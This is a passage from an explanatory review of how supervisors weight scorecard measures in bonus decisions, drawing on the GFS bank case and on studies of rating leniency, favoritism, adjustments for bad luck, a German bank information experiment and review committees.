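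### Inferring weights that nobody wrote down

A researcher can't look up the weights in a subjective plan, and can only infer them from the scores supervisors saw and the ratings and bonuses they then gave. A measure's implied weight is the influence it appears to have had on those decisions. An invented example with three branches and two measures illustrates this.

| Branch | Financial score | Customer score | Supervisor's overall rating |
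|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 50 | 71 |
| Q | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| R | 60 | 80 | 66 |

P and Q have the same customer score, but P's financial score is 20 points higher and P's rating is 14 points higher, so each financial point appears to be worth 14/20, or 0.7, of a rating point. R and Q have the same financial score, and R's 30 extra customer points add 9 points to the rating, or 0.3 per customer point. Weights of 70 percent and 30 percent reproduce all three ratings exactly, though the supervisor may not have had those numbers in mind.

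Real branches differ on many measures at once, so researchers generally use regression. It starts from an equation such as

rating = (financial weight × financial score) + (customer weight × customer score) + everything else

and finds the weights that bring the calculated ratings as close as possible to the actual ones. The method works well if "everything else" is unrelated to the measures. At GFS there are reasons to doubt this, because of the very behavior that Martin reports.

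Factors from outside the scorecard can distort a researcher's estimate of the weights. Suppose the supervisor really gave each financial point a weight of 0.35, but added 7 points to P's rating because its manager had helped a struggling branch nearby. P would still be 14 points ahead of Q, since 0.35 × 20 + 7 = 14. A researcher who didn't know about the help would conclude that the financial weight was 0.7, twice its true value. If supervisors gave such credit mainly to managers with weak profits, the researcher would underestimate the weight instead.

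Changes in criteria cause a different problem. If a supervisor gave financial results a weight of 40 percent in one quarter and 80 percent in the next, and the scores varied equally in both, pooling the quarters would give an estimated weight of 60 percent, which the supervisor never used. Analyzing each quarter separately would reveal the change, but each estimate would be based on fewer ratings.

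It is also hard to show that supervisors ignored a measure. If every branch passes its audit, the audit can't explain any difference in ratings, so its implied weight can't be estimated, even if the supervisor would have refused a bonus to anyone who failed. A similar problem arises with measures that have lost most of their variation with use, as Meyer says measures tend to do.

Comparing the weights of two measures also requires a common scale. Ittner and Larcker note that nonfinancial measures lack one, since some are in days, some in percentages and some in arbitrary survey points. Changing a waiting time from minutes to seconds divides its weight by 60, even though the supervisor's behavior stays the same. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating how much the rating changes when a measure rises by a typical amount, which also accounts for how widely its scores vary.

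The estimates still have some use. Unrecorded factors could produce a large financial weight where supervisors gave none only if those factors were consistently linked to profit. Such a link is possible, because a supervisor impressed by a branch's profit may also find other things to praise in its manager, and a regression would count that praise as part of the weight on profit.

### What counted and what didn't

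The researchers set out predictions from economics and psychology about which types of measure would get more weight. Martin gives the results as follows.

| Type expected to get more weight | Compared with | Source of the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfinancial measures that better predict financial results | Less predictive ones | Economics | Not supported |
| Objective measures | Subjective measures | Both | Supported for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
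| Outcomes | Inputs or "drivers" | Psychology | Supported for financial measures, not for strategy measures |
| External measures | Internal measures | Psychology | Supported for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
| Measures built from several indicators | Single-item measures | Psychology | Supported for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
| Measures with targets | Measures without targets | Psychology | Supported |
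| Either financial or nonfinancial measures | The other | Psychology, with no clear direction | Financial measures got more weight |

The prediction about predictive measures comes closest to testing the economic case for discretion. A supervisor with no other concerns should give more weight to a measure that predicts future profits than to one unrelated to later results, but GFS's supervisors did not do this.

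Objective measures, such as a count of new accounts, don't depend on the supervisor's opinion. Economists expect supervisors to give them more weight because they are harder to distort, and psychologists expect the same because a number is easier to use than an impression. The supervisors did favor objective financial and customer measures, but that finding fits both explanations, so it can't show that either one is right.

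Outcomes are results such as revenue, while drivers are the activities that should lead to them, such as calls to potential customers. Supervisors gave financial outcomes more weight, as predicted. This worked against part of the scorecard's purpose, which was to reward managers for useful work before the outcome arrived, even though the outcome is what the firm ultimately wants.

The predictions about external measures and measures built from several indicators received the same mixed support. External measures cover something outside the firm, such as customers' opinions, rather than its internal operations. A measure with several indicators might average many survey questions instead of using a single one.

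Supervisors gave more weight to measures with targets, without any such exception. A supervisor can't judge much from a customer score of 78 alone, but can call it a success if the target was 75 or a failure if it was 85. Setting a target might therefore have been an easy way for GFS to get supervisors to pay more attention to a neglected measure, even though it had officially left the weights open. But the study shows only that measures with targets got more weight, and GFS may have set targets for the measures it already cared about most.

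The overlap between these results makes the psychological explanations less certain. The predicted differences between objective and subjective measures, external and internal measures, and multiple and single indicators all appear for financial and customer measures but not for strategy measures. These may not be three separate findings, because a scorecard contains a limited number of measures, and an objective measure may also be external and have several indicators. If the financial and customer measures shared these features, supervisors could have favored them for only one of the features, or because they thought customers and profits were important. The strategy measures offered a chance to separate these explanations, and the predictions failed there.

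To separate them properly, a researcher would need two measures that differ in only one respect, such as a customer measure based on one question and another based on ten. A bank has no reason to design its scorecard this way, but researchers can create such measures in a laboratory, which is one reason to test the psychological causes there.

The most prominent finding was that financial measures got more weight than nonfinancial ones. Theory allowed for either result, so the finding describes what happened at GFS but doesn't favor a particular explanation of it.

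### Could the supervisors have known which measures mattered?

Supervisors could have favored predictive measures only if someone had known which measures those were. In his book, Meyer explains how a firm can find out. The firm can't measure future profit, so it takes a nonfinancial measure from an earlier period, such as last year's customer score, and checks whether it predicted the financial results that followed. If it did, and the business hasn't changed too much, the firm can cautiously use this year's score to predict next year's results.

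Finding measures that predict revenue can be simple in a small firm. Meyer describes Envirosystems, which leases waste treatment plants to places such as schools and mobile home parks. Its owner, Ed Moldt, managed it with three numbers: new leases, expiring leases, and postcards sent to consulting engineers who had recently appeared in professional directories. An engineer would typically file the postcard and respond when a project needed a temporary plant. The three measures predicted revenue over the next five to eight years to within 1 or 2 percent. Moldt found them by trial and error, which usually took two or three attempts for each of his businesses.

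An area director at a large bank is in a much worse position. Customers' reactions may take years to affect a branch's profits. By then interest rates, competitors and staff will have changed too, so the director can't rely on trial and error. Meyer argues that these delays grow with the size of the firm, and that totals for whole business units hide the effects of any one activity.

Ittner and Larcker report that head offices did not know much more. Most firms chose nonfinancial measures by intuition, and relatively few built a statistical model of which measures led to financial results. Xerox spent millions of dollars on customer surveys, assuming that satisfied customers would improve its financial performance. Its analysis of the data found no such connection, so it switched to a measure of customer loyalty that did predict results. A Xerox supervisor who had ignored the satisfaction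 score would have been right, but would have seemed to be undermining the scorecard.

GFS itself later went to great lengths to find out which activities brought in money. Meyer traces this effort to a project in Latin America that used activity-based costing, a method of tracing a firm's costs to its individual activities. The project team recommended cuts that would have damaged the business, because the method showed what an activity cost but not whether customers valued it. GFS then extended the method to revenue:

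1. Counters recorded almost every transaction between the bank and each customer, including balance inquiries and requests for documents. They covered more than 400 types of transaction and more than 100,000 customers.
2. The bank worked out the cost of each type of transaction from the activities behind it. It excluded fixed costs, leaving about 65 percent of the organization's spending.
3. It recorded how much revenue each customer brought in.
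4. It then had monthly data on each customer's transactions, costs and revenue, from which it could estimate how different transactions affected revenue.

Meyer presents this as a better approach than searching for the right measures of a whole firm or branch. But customers who ask for many documents may bring in more revenue because they are wealthy, not because the documents make them spend more. If GFS needed this much data to learn what customers paid for, area directors could hardly have learned it from quarterly scorecards.

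Some measures may also deserve weight even if they don't predict profit. Meyer makes an exception for "must-dos" such as compliance, ethics and security. A bank doesn't want branch managers to skip fraud checks, even if branches that skip them earn just as much over the next two years. A supervisor who put such a measure ahead of a more predictive one would have a good reason to depart from the economic hypothesis.

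A measure can also predict profits without reflecting the manager's merit. Suppose branches in prosperous suburbs have both happier customers and faster-growing profits. The customer score would predict profits very well, but it would mostly reflect where the branch was. Paying managers for it would reward those who happened to get the suburban branches. The bank needs a measure of what the manager changed, which may not be the most predictive one.

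These points weaken the charge that supervisors behaved irrationally. They don't support the economic case for letting supervisors set the weights, which relies on supervisors having useful knowledge that the bank can't write into a formula. Supervisors at GFS may well have had such knowledge about particular managers, but nothing in their weights suggests they knew which nonfinancial measures led to profit.

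### Noisy measures or a bias toward profit

Supervisors might also have given financial results so much weight because the other measures were unreliable. Suppose a profit figure and a customer survey each give an estimate of the same thing, the quality of a manager's work, and each contains its own random error. The most accurate average gives each measure a weight proportional to

1 / (typical error)².

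If the typical error is 5 points for profit and 10 for the survey, the weights are in the ratio 1/25 to 1/100, so profit gets 80 percent and the survey 20 percent. This is the best use of the two numbers, although an outsider might take it for a bias toward profit.

The same rule supports the opposite conclusion if changes in the local economy raise the typical error in profit to 20 points. The weights then become 20 percent for profit and 80 percent for the survey. Ittner and Larcker give reasons to expect either result. They argue that many nonfinancial measures are less exposed than accounting figures to events outside a manager's control. But they also warn that satisfaction surveys often have few respondents and questions, which makes them poor at identifying better performance.

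Their survey of 148 US financial services companies suggests that this second problem was common. Seventy-two percent considered customer-related performance an extremely important driver of long-term success, while 31 percent said the same of short-term financial performance. Yet they measured short-term financial performance considerably better. Supervisors in such firms would often have had to choose between good measures of financial performance and poor measures of the customer-related performance their firms considered more important.

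Several of the results at GFS fit this explanation. Averaging reduces random error, so supervisors had a statistical reason to prefer measures with several indicators. If four questions have independent errors of the same size, their average has half the typical error of one question. A preference for objective measures could have the same cause. The researchers classify the preference for multiple indicators as psychological, but a statistician might have recommended it too.

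Averaging can also hide useful information if the indicators measure different things. Meyer's book models the business of GFS's Western region twice, once with a branch-quality index and once with the index's separate components. If only one component in five leads customers to stay with the bank, an index that weights all five equally will mostly reflect the other four. A supervisor who trusts the index more than a single score may then be relying on a more precise measure of things that mostly don't keep customers.

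A more basic weakness of the noise explanation is that the rule above applies when two measures estimate the same thing, whereas firms use scorecards because the measures cover different things. In the earlier example, a precise sales figure can't replace a rough measure of service. If the survey's errors expose managers to too much luck, the bank should reduce the survey's weight somewhat, but not to almost nothing. Noise alone also wouldn't lead supervisors to treat predictive and unpredictive measures alike, since a survey with mostly random answers would be bad at predicting profits.

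Another possible explanation, which involves neither noise nor bias, is that supervisors favored financial results because they had to answer for them. Meyer observes that financial results add up from business units to the whole firm, while most nonfinancial measures don't. An area director can total the branches' profits and report the sum to head office, which will judge the area on it. The director can also average the branches' customer scores, but it is less clear what the director's boss would do with the average. The area manager in the Citibank teaching case may have had a similar motive.

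The evidence fits a mixture of these explanations better than any one of them. Poor measurement could explain a high weight on profit and a preference for objective measures. Supervisors' own targets could explain why the weight on profit rose over several quarters, especially if head office was paying more attention to profits. Habit or a preference for familiar numbers could also explain that rise. To tell these explanations apart, the bank could have improved the surveys in some areas but not others. If supervisors in the areas with improved surveys had then used them more, poor measurement would have been a large part of the problem.

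### What the complaints of favoritism can prove

A good supervisor might follow all three of the practices that Martin says led to the complaints. A branch manager who kept customers calm during a computer failure deserves credit even though no scorecard measure covers it. A supervisor should disregard a customer score if the survey company interviewed the wrong customers. And in a year when falling interest rates raise every branch's profit, profit should count for less. Under Baker and colleagues' model, supervisors should make that last adjustment.

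A supervisor with favorites would use the same three practices. They would add outside factors on which a favorite did well, ignore measures on which the favorite did badly, and change the criteria when the favorite's strengths changed. An employee usually can't tell from a single decision whether the supervisor was playing favorites.

Subjective weighting also gives employees reason to suspect favoritism when there is none. An employee who beats a higher-paid colleague on even one measure would have ranked higher under some other set of weights, and with eight measures, most employees will be able to find one. They can then blame the supervisor who chose the weights, whereas under a formula they could blame the plan.

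The complaints therefore don't establish whether or how often GFS's supervisors played favorites. Tracking individuals over time would give stronger evidence. If a supervisor's weights repeatedly shifted toward the strengths of the same few managers, chance or changing business conditions would be a less likely explanation. It would also help to know whether those managers' ratings fell under a new supervisor, and whether their branches later did as well as the ratings implied. Researchers have measured favoritism more directly at other firms, using pay and personnel records.

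The complaints matter even if every supervisor was impartial. If branch managers think the weights depend on who the supervisor likes, they have less reason to improve service and more reason to spend time with the supervisor. Explaining each decision might have reduced the suspicion, but it would have added to the already large amount of time the plan took.

### The end of the scorecard

GFS's decision to abandon the scorecard is less striking given how many other companies were changing their measurement systems. Meyer's chapter in Neely cites surveys by the Institute of Management Accountants, a US professional body. The 1996 survey covered about 1,300 companies, and most respondents were accountants and controllers. Sixty-three percent said they had been involved in changing their company's performance measurement system, and 60 percent said they were overhauling or replacing the whole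 system. Forty-three percent thought their measures supported top management's objectives poorly or less than adequately. Many of these companies must have been dropping systems that did not involve subjective weighting.

Martin describes a sequence in which supervisors' discretion led to complaints and the bank then dropped the scorecard. Meyer adds other reasons GFS might have wanted to drop it, including the time it took and employees' confusion about their pay. One bank's history can't show how much each of these contributed. It also doesn't show that a formula would have lasted longer, because GFS had tried one first and gave it up after employees learned to exploit it.

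GFS changed the plan in its Western region over time, so the effect of subjective weighting is mixed up with everything else that happened in those years, including the frustration left over from the earlier plans. A fairer comparison would have kept the formula in some regions while others moved to subjective weighting.

The shift toward financial results could have been enough by itself to end the scorecard. Nonfinancial measures cost money to collect and take supervisors time to consider, even if they don't affect bonuses. Once financial results determined most of the pay, GFS could have dropped the other measures from the bonus plan and left most bonuses about the same.

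## Personnel and pay records from other firms

GFS was a single bank, so its troubles may not be typical. Researchers have also examined ratings and bonuses at other firms, most of which gave supervisors less freedom than GFS did. Supervisors at those firms rated something that was hard to measure, or adjusted a measured result, while the firm usually controlled the weights.

### Ratings that are too kind and too similar

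Ratings are lenient when they are higher overall than performance warrants, and compressed when they differ less between people than performance does. The accounting researcher Frank Moers reported in 2005 that ratings at the firm he studied were more lenient and more compressed where supervisors evaluated people on several objective measures or on subjective ones. A balanced scorecard usually includes several objective measures and some subjective ones.

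Using several measures can also bring overall scores closer together without any bias. Averaging four unrelated measures, for example, halves the typical difference between people's overall scores. Meyer points out that common performance measures correlate weakly, so a firm that adds measures should expect this effect. To show that supervisors compressed the ratings, a researcher has to compare them with the scores that fixed weights would have produced. Averaging can't explain leniency, because it doesn't raise the overall level of the scores.

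Jasmijn Bol, another accounting researcher, examined in 2011 where lenient and compressed ratings come from and how they affect later performance. She found more of both where supervisors needed more effort to gather information, and where they had stronger relationships with their employees. Employees improved less after compressed ratings, but she found no significant harm from lenient ones. This makes sense if people care about the differences between ratings. The best employee still gets the largest reward if a supervisor adds half a point to everyone's rating, but not if everybody gets a 3.

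Most firms record only the final rating, which makes it hard to see what the supervisor changed. *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures* (Woods, 2008) uses records from a large federal internal audit organization that kept both the measured score and the supervisor's adjustment. The organization scored its audit managers from 1 to 5 on planning, program management, reporting and professional development. Supervisors could move each score up or down by one point. The organization then averaged the four scores with equal weights, which supervisors couldn't change, and used the average to set incentive pay. One manager with measured scores of 3 in all four areas received three upward adjustments, which raised the average to 3.75. The manager was paid $3,290, compared with a mean payment of $1,986.

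Supervisors adjusted 138 of the 444 scores that Woods examined, 128 of them upward. Woods suggests that supervisors mostly raised scores because the organization judged them partly on how well they developed their managers, so lowering a manager's score could amount to admitting their own failure. Even so, the overall ratings came close to a bell curve in the plan's first year, whereas the previous year's ratings had shown clear signs of leniency and compression. The organization had changed the rating scale, the measures and the link to pay at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show that the adjustments made ratings more accurate.

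### Making up for bad luck and hard targets

An upward adjustment may be a fair correction. In Baker and colleagues' model, supervisors should use what they learn afterwards to allow for conditions that made a good result harder to achieve. Woods found some support for this in 434 scores for 111 managers, after excluding 10 downward adjustments. Supervisors were more likely to raise a score if they thought events outside the manager's control affected the measure, and less likely if they considered the measure complete and easy to verify. A one-unit increase in his index of the effect of outside events, which ran from about −1.6 to 1.4, went with a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of an adjustment.

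But supervisors didn't respond this way to measures that managers could manipulate, or to measures that served the organization's goals poorly. They also seem to have corrected mainly for bad luck. Chance should help managers about as often as it hurts them, so supervisors removing luck from the scores would have made many more downward adjustments.

Anderson, Dekker and colleagues (2020), in *When one size does not fit all*, found a related pattern at a US specialty retailer with 74 stores. The retailer had let district managers rate store managers without stated criteria, and it based annual performance payments partly on what each manager had received before, which favored long-serving managers. It replaced this with a quarterly bonus worth up to 20 percent of salary for most managers. The bonus formula weighted sales against a target at 40 percent, sales per employee hour at 25 percent,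 expense control at 10 percent, and a rating by the district manager at 25 percent. The retailer wanted the rating to cover qualities such as a store's appearance and its employees' engagement.

Anderson and colleagues studied 262 quarterly ratings of 58 store managers. Without being asked to, district managers gave higher ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, to managers of stores with more variable sales and to managers with harder targets. The researchers interpret the higher ratings as compensation for the extra risk that a shared bonus formula imposed on some managers.

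This compensation was small. Anderson and colleagues estimate that a typical difference between stores in the variability of sales is associated with about 0.09 of a rating point, and a target 10 percent higher relative to the previous year's sales with about 0.06. The rating could earn a manager at most 5 percent of salary, a quarter of the maximum bonus. If the payment rose evenly from a rating of 1 to 5, then 0.09 of a point would be worth a little over 0.1 percent of salary, or about $60 a year for someone earning $50,000.

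Another possible explanation is that a store with unpredictable sales is harder to keep clean, stocked and properly staffed, so its manager may deserve a higher rating for ordinary-looking results. Anderson and colleagues controlled for managers' ability, which they estimated from sales before the new plan, but that estimate doesn't fully measure how well someone runs a difficult store. Managers who hit their weekly targets for sales per hour more often also got higher ratings. Able managers might do well on both, or knowing the sales results might have influenced the district manager's judgment of everything else, an effect called spillover.

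Anderson and colleagues describe a similar finding from a 2019 study by Aranda and colleagues, in which branch managers received larger subjective bonuses when their targets were high compared with the previous year's results. Aranda and colleagues see this as an unwritten agreement in which managers accept hard targets because they expect their supervisors to give them credit later. But if supervisors gave the hardest targets to the managers they thought most capable, those managers might have received larger bonuses anyway.

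### Car dealerships and the role of trust

Gibbs and colleagues (2004) studied the subjective bonuses that managers at car dealerships received in addition to a formula bonus. According to Woods, these bonuses were larger where departments depended more on each other, where the business made long-term investments in areas such as skills and reputation, and where it had made a loss. Managers with hard targets also tended to receive larger subjective bonuses.

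These are all situations in which a formula could underpay good work. But Gibbs and colleagues found no link between subjective bonuses and their measures of risk in the business environment, and no consistent link with performance measures that were incomplete, short-term or easy to manipulate. Lillis, Malina and Mundy note in *The Role of Subjectivity in Mitigating Incentive Contracting Risks* that Gibbs's team had only crude indicators of these weaknesses. For example, the team used the number of measures to indicate how completely a plan covered the job. A plan with ten sales figures would look complete by that standard even if it left out service.

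The dealerships are one of the better examples of discretion accompanying good results. *Compensation Interdependence and Performance Consequences of Managerial Discretion* (Cai, Gallani and Shin, 2019) reports that Gibbs and colleagues linked subjective bonuses to greater satisfaction with pay and higher productivity and profits. It also cites their study for the point that discretion can work badly when employees don't trust their supervisor, because they may then mistake a fair correction for bias.

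Trust might help explain why similar discretion could succeed at a dealership and fail at GFS. A department manager who trusts the owner might accept a bonus for helping another department without asking how the owner calculated it. GFS employees had already seen the bank replace two plans before they complained of favoritism. The dealership results don't establish that trust made the difference. Bonuses may have encouraged better work, but profitable dealerships can also afford larger bonuses, and people who are satisfied with their pay may find it easier to trust whoever sets it.

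### Judgments that lower a good result

Supervisors can also use discretion to lower ratings. Lillis and colleagues interviewed 12 supervisors and 26 of their subordinates, all of them managers, at an equipment manufacturer, a food manufacturer, an investment firm and a professional services firm. At all four, supervisors considered both people's results and how they had achieved them. A manager who met a profit target by refusing to help colleagues could receive a lower rating than the measured performance alone would have earned.

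Supervisors at the two manufacturers usually confirmed the measured result or lowered it after considering the manager's behavior, and rarely raised it. One supervisor at the food manufacturer said that excellent results wouldn't earn an exceptional rating if the behavior fell short, and that poor behavior could make the whole rating unsatisfactory.

Woods found almost the reverse, with 93 percent of adjustments going upward. The purpose of the adjustments may explain much of the difference. Woods's supervisors were mostly making up for measures that missed good work or reflected bad luck, while supervisors at the manufacturers were checking for good numbers that managers had achieved in ways the firm disliked. Woods also counted adjustments, whereas Lillis and colleagues relied on what people said about them. People may remember a colleague who lost a bonus for bad behavior better than one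 who quietly received an extra half point.

Compensating managers for events outside their control was a minor theme in these interviews, although it is one of the main reasons economists give for discretion. Managers at the professional services firm didn't mention it. Lillis and colleagues suggest that archival studies emphasize compensation for risk partly because researchers can see it more easily. When a supervisor investigates a good result and decides that the manager earned it properly, the bonus stays the same, so pay records don't show that judgment. Lillis and colleagues chose firms because they used discretion, and senior managers helped choose the interviewees, so the interviews are better evidence of how supervisors explain their decisions than of how often those decisions are right.

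### How much these records can show about favoritism

To show favoritism, a researcher needs information about personal ties as well as ratings and performance. Moers found leniency, but a supervisor can overrate everyone equally. Bol comes closer because she considered the strength of the relationship between supervisor and employee, and found more compression where relationships were stronger. A close relationship might also give the supervisor better information about someone's work, but that probably doesn't explain the compression, because better information should make it easier to tell good and bad performers apart.

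Woods asked managers and supervisors directly about favoritism, including whether supervisors used adjustments to increase some managers' rewards relative to others' or to improve their personal relationship with a manager. An upward adjustment was about 20 percentage points more likely in divisions that scored one point higher on the seven-point favoritism scale. It was about 38 percentage points more likely for each additional point on a similar scale of how hard managers tried to impress their supervisors.

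These are large differences, but they are weak evidence that supervisors had favorites:

- A supervisor who rewards the best managers also increases their rewards relative to others', so the first question could count fair treatment as favoritism.
- Woods averaged the answers within each division. He therefore had only 12 divisions to compare on favoritism, even though he had 434 scores, and only 39 of the 130 managers responded to the survey.
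- Employees who see many unexplained adjustments may suspect favoritism for that reason. The adjustments would then cause the reports of favoritism, not the other way around.

Woods himself observes that there are many complaints of perceived favoritism, including those at GFS, but little evidence that it actually exists.

Anderson and colleagues used a more objective indicator, the store manager's years in the job. District managers at the retailer had usually been in their jobs longer than the store managers below them, so this figure roughly matched how long the two had worked together. It was unrelated to ratings among the 52 managers with available data. The finding counts against a simple preference for familiar people, but the length of a working relationship doesn't show whether two people like each other.

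Researchers would also have trouble telling favoritism from concern about costs in pay records that didn't include employees' outside job offers. In interviews that Lillis and colleagues conducted at the investment firm, which had no bonus formula, a supervisor said of promising employees, "I may have to overpay them for a couple of years." The supervisor was thinking of the cost of replacing them, but a colleague could easily take the extra pay for favoritism.

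### A German bank gives its supervisors better information

In 2003 a German retail bank ran an experiment that gave supervisors in some branches better data than those in others. *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) analyzes the results from the bank's more than 250 branches. The results bear on whether poor information pushed supervisors at GFS toward profit, although the data in the experiment were about profit.

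Each branch had a manager and, on average, about eight employees, counting part-time staff as fractions. If the branch met its profit target, it received a bonus pool, which the manager divided among the employees. The average bonus was about 3.5 percent of an employee's salary for the quarter. Managers knew their branch's profit, but the software didn't show how much each employee had contributed. Some kept notes on individual sales, but this took a lot of time and few did it systematically.

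The bank wanted to start measuring individual performance, and it agreed with its works council, the elected body that represents employees, to run a pilot. It grouped its branches by size, growth and profit per employee, and randomly chose 23 from within the groups. From July to December, the managers of these branches could see the profit from each employee's sales. The bank told them to set individual targets and divide the bonus pool according to the results. Managers at the other branches continued to rely on judgment.

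Total profits in the selected branches rose by about 2 percent compared with the others. Most of the improvement came from products that had previously contributed little. In the table, "small" branches have six or fewer full-time-equivalent employees, and "unclear" marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Product | Share of profit beforehand | Effect, all branches | Effect, small branches | Effect, larger branches |
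|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 92% | +0.7% (unclear) | −2.75% | +1.6% (unclear) |
| Investments | 6% | +18% | +28% | +15% |
| Credit cards | 2% | +10% | +3% (unclear) | +11% |
| Savings plans | 1% | +42% | +2% (unclear) | +52% |
| Total | 100% | +2.0% | −0.5% (unclear) | +2.6% |

The large percentage increases for minor products add little money. For every €100 of profit beforehand, an 18 percent increase in investment profits adds about €1, the increase in savings plans about 30 cents, and the increase in credit cards about 20 cents. The government also contributed a lot to the savings increase when it published a draft law in September to abolish a subsidy for new savings plans. Employees in the selected branches took much more advantage of the resulting rush than those in other branches.

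### Why a busy supervisor might neglect minor products

Manthei and Sliwka explain these results with a model in which supervisors are honest and unbiased but have limited time. A supervisor wants to estimate how much each employee contributes to profit. Each hour spent examining one employee's sales of one product provides another imperfect piece of information. The supervisor combines this information with what they already expected, so only part of any extra effort shows up in the evaluation. After t hours, that part is

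t × (variance of performance) / [t × (variance of performance) + (error variance of one hour's information)].

If the two variances are equal, this is t/(t + 1). After one hour, the employee gets half the credit for an improvement, and after five hours, five-sixths.

An accurate estimate matters more for a more profitable product, so the supervisor spends more time on it. If the variances are equal and there is enough time to examine both products, the best plan divides the hours so that each product's hours plus one are proportional to its profitability. In an invented example, loans are three times as profitable as investments and the supervisor has 12 hours to evaluate everyone.

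| Employees | Hours per employee on loans | Hours per employee on investments | Credit for better loan sales | Credit for better investment sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 73% | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

When the supervisor has six employees, he or she ignores investment sales completely, even though the firm values them and the supervisor doesn't dislike them. Employees who understand this will neglect investment sales too. Accurate data on every employee raise all the credits to 100 percent, and the increase is greatest for investments in the larger teams.

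In the model, supervisors who are short of time concentrate on whatever matters most to profit, which could explain the drift at GFS even if no supervisor was biased or acted in bad faith. However, Manthei and Sliwka did not study GFS, and their model makes profit the supervisor's only goal, while the GFS scorecard was supposed to make supervisors care about other things.

### How well the experiment supports this explanation

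The increase in sales of minor products fits the model. Manthei and Sliwka also emphasize that profits rose by more than 5 percent in the largest fifth of branches, where managers had the most people to watch, and hardly at all in the smallest fifth. But the result for large branches depends on the cutoff. When the largest and smallest groups each include 30 percent of branches instead, profits rose by about 3.7 percent in the middle group and about 1.9 percent in the largest, while the small branches still gained nothing. The evidence that small branches benefited less is therefore stronger than the evidence that the benefit kept growing with size.

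In small branches, loan profits fell by 2.75 percent. Manthei and Sliwka think this happened because everyone there sold every product, so time spent on investment customers left less time for loans. Larger branches had more room for employees to specialize. A loan brought in roughly five times as much profit as an investment sale, so the small branches' extra investment sales did not raise their total profits. Measuring a neglected task better can therefore take effort away from a more valuable one, even when the measure is accurate.

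The experiment also produced some apparent gaming. The bank announced the new system to the selected branches two months before it began. Employees immediately arranged about 11 percent more customer appointments, but profits didn't rise until July, when the bank started tracking individual sales. For most product categories, June appointments also predicted July profits more strongly in these branches than in the others. Manthei and Sliwka conclude that employees delayed sales until they would count. The statistical evidence for the delay is fairly weak, but a bank representative confirmed that employees could influence the timing of sales, especially for investments.

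The main limitation is that Manthei and Sliwka had no data on individual bonuses. They can show that employees sold different products, but not how managers had weighted those products before or during the experiment. The selected branches also received better information, individual targets, and an instruction to pay according to results, all at the same time, and any of these could have increased sales. Employees in a large branch might also have worked harder because they could no longer leave the work to colleagues and share the bonus.

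The bank introduced the system everywhere after the experiment. A 2 percent increase in profit at little cost was a good result for the bank. But the experiment measured success by profit and gave supervisors more information about profit, so it can't show whether customers received better advice, or what supervisors would have done with better information about service.

### When one employee's reward costs another's

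A branch manager who divides a fixed pool can't increase one bonus without reducing another. Cai and colleagues studied this problem at a company that paid a monthly bonus to every member of its best department and deducted pay from members of its worst. The company ranked departments on objective measures, but executives could choose different winners and losers. The executives considered factors such as morale, attitude and bad luck, with no fixed weights. The company then announced both the measured ranking and the executives' decision, so everyone could see who had lost out.

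Departments that received a reward through an executive's judgment performed better the next month, while the departments that would otherwise have won performed worse. Departments that executives chose to penalize also got worse, and those they spared improved.

One explanation is that the executives judged the work correctly. If a department had done good work that the measures missed, its measured results might improve later even if the bonus had no effect. Ederhof reported in 2010 that chief executives' discretionary bonuses also tended to precede better accounting results. The other explanation is that people respond to how the company treats them, and work less after losing a reward they thought they had earned.

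Cai and colleagues think both explanations are correct. The effects on departments that executives had directly rewarded or penalized disappeared or reversed in the second month, while the effects on departments that had missed a reward or penalty lasted. If executives had only identified the better departments, the effects of direct rewards and penalties should have lasted too. The researchers also asked people online to imagine working under a similar bonus system. Those who received a reward through a manager's judgment felt more motivated, and those who lost one felt less so.

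A top-ranked department might also decline because its luck ran out, but departments that ranked first and received their reward did not show the same decline, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. However, the company's executives chose when to override the ranking, so those months may have been unusual in other ways.

A firm that leaves the weights to supervisors therefore has to consider the effect on those who lose, as well as whether the person who gained deserved it. When a supervisor gives more weight to customer service, managers with high profits may lose bonuses they expected. The supervisor might be right to do this and still discourage some of the firm's best performers.

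### Committees that review ratings

Some firms ask a panel to check supervisors' judgments before they affect pay. Three of the four firms that Lillis and colleagues studied did this, with panels made up of the employee's supervisor and other supervisors or more senior managers. The other members could contribute information that the supervisor lacked. For example, an employee who cooperated well with their boss might have a reputation for being difficult with other departments.

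The panels usually confirmed the supervisor's rating. Lillis and colleagues say this agrees with two earlier studies, by Bol and colleagues (2018) and Demeré and colleagues (2019), in which committees changed ratings and bonuses in only a minority of cases. These and related studies indicate that committees discourage lenient ratings and help supervisors apply the same standards.

A committee that rarely changes ratings may be working well or doing very little. Supervisors who expect to defend their ratings may prepare more carefully and avoid obvious favoritism, leaving the committee little to correct. But they may also, as in Prendergast and Topel's model, propose whatever ratings they expect the committee to accept, which would increase compression. A firm could distinguish these effects by introducing committees in some divisions and comparing supervisors' initial ratings there with those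 elsewhere.

Committees can also distort ratings. The professional services firm expected its ratings to follow a set distribution, and an employee there said that 10 percent of people had to receive a low grade. This prevents a supervisor from rating everyone highly, but it can result in a low grade for an adequate performer whose colleagues are excellent. The committee also depends on the information it receives, and another interviewee at the firm said that people avoided asking for feedback from colleagues who were likely to criticize them, although the committee knew this.

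Review by division managers, who could override supervisors' evaluations, didn't eliminate generosity at Woods's audit organization either. The records still contained nearly 13 upward adjustments for every downward one.

### Which firms resemble GFS

GFS's open weights most closely resemble the arrangement at the four firms that Lillis and colleagues studied, where supervisors decided how to balance measured results against behavior. Supervisors at the other firms made a different kind of decision.

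| What supervisors decided | Firm | What limited their discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GFS | The scorecard listed the measures, but supervisors also used other factors |
| Weights, in part | Four firms in Lillis and colleagues | Three had rating scales and review panels |
| Rating of a quality | Retailer in Anderson and colleagues | The rating always counted for 25 percent of the formula |
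| Rating of each employee's contribution | German bank before the experiment, in Manthei and Sliwka | Branch profit determined the size of the pool |
| Adjustment of a result | Audit organization in Woods | One point per measure, with equal weights |
| Override of a ranking | Company in Cai and colleagues | The company published the original ranking |
| Additional bonus | Car dealerships in Gibbs and colleagues | A separate formula bonus remained in place |

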